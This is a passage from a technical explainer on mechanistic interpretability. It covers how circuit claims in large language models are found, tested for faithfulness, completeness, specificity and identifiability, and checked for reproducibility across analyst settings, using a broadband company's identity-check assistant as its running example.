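A circuit entry makes a larger claim than an entry for a probe or a feature. The broadband company might want to record that a certain group of attention heads carries the result of the identity check to the assistant's decision to disclose account details. This claim covers both where the computation happens and what the heads compute. Either part can be wrong on its own, and the standard tests mostly check the location.

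### How analysts find a circuit

The analyst first treats the whole trained model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, or sometimes individual MLP neurons. The residual stream connects each node to all the later ones, so the graph starts with far more edges than the circuit will keep.

Next, the analyst writes pairs of clean and corrupt prompts, x and x′, which here differ only in whether the customer passed the identity check. The analyst also chooses a measure of behaviour, L, often the logit difference, which is the trained model's score for one next token minus its score for another. Here, L could be the score for a word that begins a disclosure minus the score for a word that begins a refusal.

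Activation patching then gives one component u its corrupt-prompt activation during a clean run and measures the change in L:

effect(u) = L(x) − L(x; do(h_u := h_u(x′)))

If L is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 1.0 after the swap, u has an effect of 3.0. A component that produces the same output for both prompts has an effect of zero, even if the assistant needs it to write English. The choice of corrupt prompt therefore limits which components the analyst can find.

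Finally, the analyst prunes the graph by ranking the components, keeping those above a cut-off, and switching off the rest to see whether the behaviour persists. The crudest way to switch off a component is to set its activations to zero, but later components may rely on those activations being at their usual level. Many analysts instead use mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a reference set of prompts.

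### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupt prompts contained three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition of "John".

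The team worked backwards from the output, finding first the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on. At each step, they swapped activations only along the route under test. This gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Roughly, early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and later heads use this to steer the "name movers" away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

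Separate tests supported these descriptions. If a name mover copies whatever name it attends to, its output should favour that name even outside the original sentences. The team simulated this attention for many names, and the attended name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When the team switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which the team called backup name movers, took over their function. If the broadband company's analyst disables a group of heads and sees little change in the output, the disabled heads may still contribute to it in normal operation.

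### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole trained model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average logit difference when everything outside a set of components S is mean-ablated.

The first test is faithfulness. The difference between the trained model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. For the circuit of 26 heads it was 0.46, and the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

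A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a trained model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough. Each is perfectly faithful on its own. The completeness test catches this by removing the same components K from both the circuit and the whole trained model and comparing the results:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K within C.

If C is one of the two identical circuits and K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the trained model still works because it has the other one, so the gap is large. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search, which picked components one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues reported this failure and could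 not explain most of the sets that caused it.

Minimality tests for unnecessary parts. For each component v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large.

Every head passed, although the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The team also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing components at random easily showed that it was less complete. An auditor who compared the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete description.

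The circuit also covers only part of the computation. The experiments left the MLPs running, and the trained model could not do the task when the team switched off every MLP after the first layer. But the circuit did lead to a correct prediction that repeating both names should confuse the trained model if it relies on detecting repeated names. With an extra sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". The team acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

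### Circuits made of single neurons

An attention head or an MLP is a large unit, so some analysts look for circuits among individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. A clean prompt might be "The parents", which calls for "are", and its corrupt partner "The parent", which calls for "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. Their scores were

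faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the result with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. About 200 neurons came close to both, which was as good as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Two choices made the difference. Measuring neurons inside the MLP instead of at its output made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a newer way of estimating each neuron's effect, relevance patching, closed the remaining gap. Neurons belong to the trained model itself, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error to report.

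This completeness score is weaker than the test Wang and colleagues used. It covers only the case where K is the whole circuit, but a search over smaller sets exposed the gaps in GPT-2 small. An entry that reports "completeness" therefore has to give the formula.

Arora and colleagues found the connections harder to simplify than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many for anyone to read.

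They also traced how the chat version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons, from which the team chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the top answer for five of the six groups. With "Texas" suppressed, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence about those five groups, but an entry that showed only the six groups would omit the other 234 neurons, which also had high scores.

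### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests two properties that the usual criteria don't cover. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter across examples, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others.

They studied six tasks, including addition and the indirect object task, in five open-weight models. For each of 1,000 examples per task they found the top 10% of nodes, Cᵢ. The task's circuit S consisted of the nodes that appeared for at least half the examples. Consistency was then

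reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

The specificity test measured accuracy on 200 new examples after setting the circuit's activations to zero. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after zeroing its own circuit, minus the average drop after zeroing the other tasks' circuits.

They used two methods to score nodes throughout. EAP-IG averages the gradient estimate over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs, and RelP is the relevance patching method that Arora and colleagues used.

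| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to each task. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. If the same holds for the broadband company's assistant, a circuit for "acting on the identity check" could consist largely of parts that the assistant needs for every reply. Neuron circuits were inconsistent, with few neurons recurring from one example to the next.

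Low reuse of neurons can be consistent with 200 neurons being enough for subject–verb agreement, because the experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their average effect over sentences with nearly identical wording. Li and Subramani compared the lists of neurons for individual examples, in tasks with more varied content. A neuron circuit may therefore describe a narrow template well without describing the whole task, so the company would need to check reuse over real chats as well as over the prompts the analyst wrote.

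The scoring method also had a surprisingly large effect on the circuits found. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLPs on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Li and Subramani mention a more favourable reading, in which trained models generalise by reusing the same parts for many purposes. The shared parts would then be a real finding about the trained model, but an entry still could not present them as the mechanism for one task. Heads and MLPs can sometimes be specific to a task, as they were for addition. When the researchers removed only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

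### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Even if the company's circuit passes every test so far, another circuit might pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

The researchers used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that agreed with its activations. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 readings. They also started from two candidate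 algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. The last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

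These counts probably overstate the difficulty for a language model. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so matching its behaviour is an easy test, whereas a circuit for disclosure decisions would have to match the assistant over thousands of varied chats. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a neuron that has little effect. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should demonstrate it. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

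They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour, which several explanations can do equally well. This reply works for some concerns but not others. If a regulator asks whether the identity check affects disclosure, the answer is the same for any two circuits that both run from the check to the decision. If a developer asks which heads to retrain, the answer depends on which circuit the analyst uses. The analyst should therefore search for alternatives with other methods and cut-offs, and claim only what the surviving circuits have in common.

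### Testing a proposed algorithm

Analysts can also start from an algorithm and test whether the trained model implements it. The company's algorithm might contain one internal variable, "identity confirmed", that determines whether the system discloses information or refuses.

Causal abstraction is the framework for such tests. The analyst trains an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations so that a few of the resulting numbers stand for the variable. They run the trained model on one prompt, replace those numbers with their values from a second prompt, convert the result back to activations with φ⁻¹, and let the run continue. If the second customer failed the identity check, the output should change to a refusal. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the trained model gives the output the algorithm predicts.

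Most researchers use a linear φ, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, the test is almost empty. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer preserves all the information in the input
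- some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output
- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm for the task, some map φ matches it perfectly to the network. Roughly, φ can be complicated enough to recover the whole input, compute what the algorithm would do, and write activations that force the right output, so the map performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

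The team also trained such maps. On the indirect object task, a flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues themselves point out that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is limited reassurance, because their accuracy figures come from held-out examples.

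Another reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the framework, treats the choice of map as part of the wider question of which operations on a network can count as evidence. It notes that some small networks have non-linear representations, but as of August 2025 nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, though the assumption that models represent causal variables linearly may turn out to be wrong.

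*Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can also mislead, by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the analyst was looking for. In one grammar task, a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations are less flexible, but they did not reveal meaningful representations in harder tasks.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without anyone knowing which part of the network represents which variable. A claim about where a variable is represented also requires that each variable have its own separate block of the network.

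To guard against the problem shown by the experiments on random weights, the analyst can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report both accuracies. If the map is nearly as accurate on the untrained copy, the result is not evidence of what the assistant learned.

### Two explanations of one network

A dispute over a network that does group arithmetic shows how researchers can agree on the data but disagree about what a circuit computes. The network combines permutations of five objects, such as shuffles of five cards. Given two of the 120 possible shuffles, it must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses this task, trains on 40% of the possible pairs and keeps 8,640 for testing.

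Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. According to this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score. Scores of this form, for two choices of ρ, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's actual scores. Removing the parts that the account treated as noise did no harm.

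*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted the shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put card 1 in position 5. Typically, a neuron adds a number for the class of a to a number for the class of b, and the sum is zero only if the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's target class. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and position, identify the answer.

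This account predicts that reversing the sign of both numbers should be harmless, but reversing only one should ruin the result, because only a sum of zero matters. Across 128 networks, reversing both left average accuracy at 100%, while reversing one reduced it to 0%. When the team replaced the function that sets negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive, the network's errors became smaller, which the matrix account does not predict. Most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, because the number of classes that two shuffles share correlates with the trace.

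In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors. Each neuron's number depends only on where one of these vectors lands, so it can take only a few values, which produces the classes that Stander and colleagues saw.

Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy for the network. Even if the explanation is wrong, this minimum cannot exceed the true accuracy. Testing the network on every input pair gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the calculation faster. The new explanation made it three times faster and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful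 guarantee. For the remaining 55%, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the calculated minimum may be too far below the true accuracy.

The company's analyst cannot list every possible chat, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct reply, so this kind of proof is not yet possible. But the analyst can do what Stander and colleagues did and look for an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results. If an entry's only evidence is that the behaviour stops when the heads are turned off, it has support for a claim about where the computation happens, but little evidence about what the computation is.

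### Assumptions a circuit entry must disclose

Lin and Liu have a name for treating a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established a causal claim: "validation metric substitution". It is one of the four dimensions on which their audit coded ten papers:

| Dimension | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| A. Type of claim in the abstract | 8 implied a causal claim; 2 made one openly but did not say what justified it |
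| B. Assumptions in the main text | 6 discussed them in part, 4 not at all |
| C. A test that could show the claim to be false | None had a full test; 3 had a partial one |
| D. A score used in place of assumptions | 5 did this, 3 did it in part, 2 kept them separate |

Both papers that passed on dimension D were critiques of methods, but the coding seems harsh in at least one case. Lin and Liu record no such test for the indirect object paper and write that it never engaged with parallel routes. Although Wang and colleagues did not list their assumptions in that paper, they did test one of the most important. They discovered the backup heads, searched for sets of heads that would break their own circuit, and reported finding some.

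The first three rows below adapt the assumptions that Lin and Liu name for activation patching. The other rows follow from the experiments on consistency, specificity, identifiability and alignment maps.

| Assumption | Evidence to report | What to claim if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit contains every important route | The largest gap from a greedy completeness search | These components contribute to the behaviour |
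| Patching does not activate a dormant route | Effects of components outside the circuit, before and after patching | The effect occurs under intervention, and perhaps not in normal use |
| The logit difference stands for the behaviour | Full replies under the same intervention | The circuit affects the first word of the reply |
| The corrupt prompts change only the intended fact | Results with a second, differently worded set | The circuit responds to these prompts |
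| The same components matter throughout the scope | Reuse across real chats | The circuit describes the tested template |
| The circuit is specific to the behaviour | Damage from removing other tasks' circuits and random sets of equal size | The behaviour needs these components, as other tasks do |
| No different circuit passes equally well | Circuits from other methods and cut-offs | Only what the circuits share |
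| The alignment map, if there is one, does not do the work | Its accuracy on an untrained network | No claim about the algorithm |

Such a list could become boilerplate, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, so each row needs a result or "not tested". The claim for the identity check might read (numbers invented): "On 400 pairs of English billing chats, patching these nine heads with their activations from a failed check turns 71% of disclosures into refusals. A greedy search found two more heads that can partly replace them. A second method found a circuit that shares six of the nine. We have not tested whether other tasks need these heads."

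## Testing whether a second analyst reaches the same claim

In the entry on the identity check, a second method found a circuit that included only six of the original nine heads. An auditor will want to know what a third method would find, or what another analyst would find using the same method with a different metric. If the written claim changes each time, the entry mostly records one analyst's choices.

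A pre-registered study from August 2026 measured how often the claim changes. Pre-registration means publishing the design and the criteria for success before running the experiment. The question was whether two competent analysts would write the same statement in the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act if they examined the same system with the same software but chose different defensible settings.

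### One model, one task and 15,840 settings

The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, where the correct completion is "Mary". It varied seven choices, including the search objective, the method of switching components off, the metric for the behaviour and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, so an analyst could defend any of them. The options gave 15,840 full combinations, each of which is called an analysis setting.

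A short program, the claim map, then turned each circuit into a structured statement for Annex IV. Each statement recorded the circuit's size and the band of layers it occupies. Because the map is fixed code, the same circuit always produces the same statement, so two statements cannot differ only in phrasing.

Of the 15,840 settings, 7,561 produced a claim. Two of these settings, drawn at random, gave different claims 73.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The most common claim came from 41.1% of the 7,561. The two most common claims contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. The circuits also had little in common. Their median Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was 4%.

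The study had no second analyst and gave every combination equal weight. Real analysts often keep the software's defaults or copy the settings of a well-known paper, so two of them would probably agree more often than these figures suggest. That agreement would be weak evidence for the claim, because both might have adopted the same arbitrary choice.

### The flip rate and the filing rule

Suppose N settings produce a claim, and n_c of them produce claim c. The flip rate is the probability that two different settings disagree:

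F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The study also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of the commonest claim, which is the largest n_c divided by N. The claim is "filable" at a tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose six of ten settings place a behaviour in early layers, three in late layers and one in both. Of the 45 possible pairs of settings, 15 agree on early layers and three agree on late layers. The other 27 disagree, so the flip rate is 0.60. The top share, six of ten, happens to be 0.60 as well. At a tolerance of 0.20, the top share would have to reach 0.80, so the claim fails. In the study, the top share was 41.1%, so a claim could pass only at a tolerance of about 0.59, and most settings would contradict the claim being filed.

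Passing requires only fairly modest agreement. If exactly 80% of a large set of settings agree, the flip rate is still between 32% and 36%, depending on how the remaining 20% split.

The rule also has a loophole because it tests the share of settings that support the most common claim but does not require the company to file that claim. If 80% of settings pointed to late layers, a company could satisfy the rule and still file "early layers". An entry should therefore report the share of settings that support its own claim.

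The other loophole is that the company writes the list of settings. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a cell biology study, 3.8% of cells received conflicting assignments across 24 settings of one algorithm, compared with 17.3% across 24 settings spread over two algorithms. A company could likewise lower its flip rate by listing one discovery method and many random seeds, so an auditor should read the list before the score.

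### Where the disagreement comes from

The metric was the most influential single choice. When the study compared only settings with the same metric, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 59.4%, so most flips would remain even if a regulator standardised the metric.

Circuit size mattered more. Analysts do not choose it directly, because the rule for keeping edges determines it, but it is part of the claim. When the study removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.1% (25.5% to 28.6%), still above the limit set in advance. Much of the headline flip rate therefore comes from comparing small circuits with large ones.

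The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. The table gives the flip rate at each size, along with the rate for random circuits, which are sets of edges chosen by chance and passed through the same claim map.

| Edges in the circuit | Settings | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
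| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 89% of the equal-size pairs come from the rows for 10 and 10,000 edges, so the average mostly combines flip rates of 45% and zero. Circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, the sizes a person might hope to interpret, had flip rates between 34% and 58%. The largest circuits always gave the same claim, but GPT-2 small has only about 32,500 edges in the usual graph. A circuit with 10,000 of them probably reaches every layer, so the claim that it does is stable but uninformative.

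Up to 200 edges, discovered circuits were steadier than random circuits of the same size, which is evidence that the search methods respond to something in the trained model. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits were steadier. This is probably because random edges at that size are spread so evenly over the layers that the map nearly always returns the same statement, while discovered circuits remain concentrated in places that depend on the settings.

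### Many circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges might each describe part of the same computation. The analysts would then disagree about the description while being right about the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this possibility.

They used a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and should then produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which are open-weight language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits for the same task.

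Circuits from the same band overlapped by 39% to 80%, depending on the model, and the largest model had the lowest overlap. Yet a circuit from one search performed about as well on the data from another, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added the edges that appeared in only one band to a core common to all conditions. On other bands, these edges produced 81% to 97% of the accuracy gain they produced on their own band, so they were not specialised for that band.

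To check that such tests can detect different mechanisms, the team trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling an answer from a memorised table. In the six networks where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules used different parts, circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

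These experiments kept the main search method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas the August study varied the method and found much lower overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the August study's conditions in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Working with GPT-2 on the indirect object task, they found two subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Each subgraph gave the right answer on every example when all other edges were set to zero. This shows that such pairs exist, but the search penalised overlap, so ordinary searches may rarely find them. Unlike Bayat Makou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that the network contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, though low overlap is compatible with either view.

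The August study answers the objection by comparing how the circuits behave. For each pair of circuits, it counted the prompts on which both were right or both were wrong. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Some agreement is due to luck, however. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

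In this formula, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from each circuit's overall success rate. The circuits scored 0.015, barely better than chance. The study concludes that they are not interchangeable and that the objection fails. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for audio models, uses the same formula.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that two circuits carry out different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found low kappa even between circuits that they consider interchangeable. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band. If a circuit is right 95% of the time, its few mistakes may fall on borderline prompts, where small differences can change the answer. Two circuits could then carry out the same computation and still make unrelated mistakes.

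Small circuits have a different problem, which is low accuracy. In the August study, accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between two names would give about 51%. Two circuits at that level give unrelated answers whatever edges they contain. Many of the settings that produced a claim therefore seem to have produced circuits that barely perform the task. Those circuits aren't good evidence for one mechanism or for several, and an analyst who checked their accuracy would have discarded them.

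The study had also predicted that written claims would vary more than the circuits' behaviour. Over all settings the difference was 33 percentage points, well above its threshold of 10. But the difference missed the threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes, and at five of those six the claims varied less than the behaviour, so the overall figure is hard to rely on.

The objection has limited force for an architecture description. Even if it is correct and one mechanism can appear as a circuit in early or late layers, an entry that says "early layers" still depends on the analyst's settings. The remedy is to claim only what the circuits have in common, as with the non-identifiability that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks.

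### How far the result reaches

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the study covers only one task. Larger models have more layers, so claims about location could differ more, but the study includes no prediction of whether the flip rate would rise or fall. The study reports that a replication on Pythia-160m, with three random seeds instead of five, is pre-registered but not yet run. Pythia-160m is from a different family but is about the same size, so even a successful replication would provide little evidence about larger models.

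Circuit searches also appear to be unstable in models other than GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled datasets for three tasks and three models. The average overlap was 56%, and circuits varied more in two Llama models with a billion parameters each than in GPT-2 small. Changing the method could have a larger effect. On one task, a circuit found with one combination of options overlapped only 9% with the median circuit. These results compare circuits' edges, so they don't show how often a written claim would flip.

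Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improved the gradient estimate behind EAP-IG. The new method tracks how far each activation moves at every step between the corrupt and clean prompts, instead of assuming equal steps. Its circuits were at least as stable on resampled data as those from EAP-IG. But prompts with different templates still gave different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap.

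Méloux, Portet and Peyrard had found an average overlap of 80% after paraphrasing, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging gives a steadier circuit, but it can hide that the trained model handles two kinds of wording differently. An entry's scope should therefore list the templates, and its author should check each one separately.

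The August study also discarded 52.3% of its settings, with a higher discard rate for some metrics than for others. One of the software's seven documented search objectives did not run on this task. The most common claim came from 41.1% of the settings that produced a claim, but only about 20% of all the settings tried. The software lacks some defensible methods, but this doesn't make the flip rate a lower bound, as the study claims, because the missing methods might mostly support the most common claim and so reduce the rate.

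The handwritten claim map is perhaps the largest source of doubt, because a different map would give a different flip rate for the same circuits. The rate would be zero if the map recorded only that a circuit exists, while nearly every pair would disagree if it listed every edge. Annex IV does not mention bands of layers, so the 73.2% applies to one reasonable way of writing the statement.

The study is good evidence that an analyst's settings can determine the location recorded in a circuit entry. It is much weaker evidence of how often different settings would change entries in general, because that depends on the trained model, the task and the wording of the claim.

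### Steps for the author of an entry

The study turns its method into a protocol that does not require a regulator to decide which setting is correct. The version below adds a minimum accuracy, a comparison with random circuits, and a test of the claim the company files.

1. List the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and timestamp the list before running anything. Include different methods as well as different seeds.
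2. Write the claim map as code, with as much detail as the concern needs.
3. Set a minimum accuracy for circuits, run every setting, and report how many failed under each option.
4. Calculate the flip rate and the share of settings that support the entry's claim. Repeat both calculations for circuits of similar size.
5. Run the claim map on random circuits of the same sizes.
6. File the claim if its share meets the agreed tolerance. If it does not, file a broader claim that was in the map from the start, or record that the finding depends on the settings.

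The broadband company could apply these steps to the heads that seem to carry the result of the identity check. The numbers in this example are invented. Three search methods, two ways of switching components off, two metrics, two sets of prompts and two seeds give 48 settings. Forty of them produce circuits that meet the minimum accuracy. The heads are in the middle layers in twenty of these circuits, in late layers in fourteen and in both in six. The top share for location is 50% and the flip rate is 62%, so the company should not file a claim about location.

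The map also records the effect of each circuit. In 37 of the 40 cases (93%), patching in the activations from a failed check turns most disclosures into refusals. This share passes at a tolerance of 0.10, but it falls to 77% if the eight failed settings count as disagreement, so the entry should give both figures. The regulator can use this claim to answer its question about disclosure, but the developer can't use it to determine which heads to retrain.

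An author who needs to show readers a single circuit could build one from many searches. Parekh's *The Parliament in the Model* proposes varying the method, examples and cut-off, then keeping the edges that appear in more than half of the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend at least three searches and a majority vote, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. If the searches overlap as little as those in the August study, few edges may receive a majority. The author would also have to test the combined circuit for faithfulness, because no single search produced it.

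Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% over at least 100 resampled datasets. This is a useful check on a diagram of the circuit, but a broader claim, such as one about the effect of the identity check, could hold even if the diagram fails.

Computing time will limit how many settings a company can try. The August study describes the flip rate as taking little compute to measure compared with the searches that produce the circuits. This is true once the searches have been run, but a company would normally run only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to find their 75 circuits, including selecting cut-offs, and their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Gradient methods are faster, so a company might use them for most settings and confirm a sample with actual interventions.

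AI agents could do much of the work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used them to reanalyse 324 finance papers under alternative specifications. One agent fixed the list of alternatives before any agent estimated them, no agent checked its own work, and a script checked the files after every step. These safeguards would also suit an interpretability entry, but the finance claims were easier to compare than interpretability claims would be, because each concerned the direction of an effect.

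### Extending the test to probes and features

PRIV-03 is the claim that one particular probe, stored in one file, flags 93% of disclosures in a test set. A second analyst who trains a different probe neither confirms nor refutes it. The relevant choices in the test are who writes the drafts, how people label doubtful cases, and which chats count as in scope. With the probe and its threshold held fixed, the claim map could be as simple as "at least 90% caught" or "fewer than 90% caught".

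A claim that personal data is readable at layer 18 is more general, so it should still hold with a different probe. The list of settings would then include the training drafts, the penalty on large weights, the text position and the random seed. Each setting would also need its own shuffled-label control.

Claims about features are harder to reproduce, because feature 4,112 may have no counterpart after the analyst retrains the sparse autoencoder. Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that the problem is more fundamental, because a network's behaviour alone does not determine its features. An invertible transformation can make a representation unintelligible without changing what the network does. Researchers have reasons for preferring linear directions, but Srinivas considers it risky to depend on structure that the network may have only by accident.

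The claim map for a feature should therefore test what the feature does, regardless of its number in the dictionary. For the company's inventory, the map could show whether a retrained autoencoder contains any feature that is active on at least 80% of independently chosen phone numbers and on at most 5% of order numbers, prices and dates. The settings would vary in dictionary size, sparsity, seed and training text. A larger dictionary might split phone numbers by country, leaving no single feature that passes the test, so the author should decide beforehand whether a small group of features may count as one.

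## Keeping the view valid when the trained model changes

Every result in the broadband company's view describes one set of weights, and the company is unlikely to run those weights for long. It may compress the trained model to save money, train it on newer chats, or replace it. After each change, someone has to work out which entries still hold, which need new tests and which to withdraw. Where the law requires up-to-date technical documentation, each change also affects compliance.

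### Tying an entry to a version

Quantization compresses a trained model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The simplest method picks a step size s for a group of weights and replaces each weight w with

ŵ = s · round(w / s).

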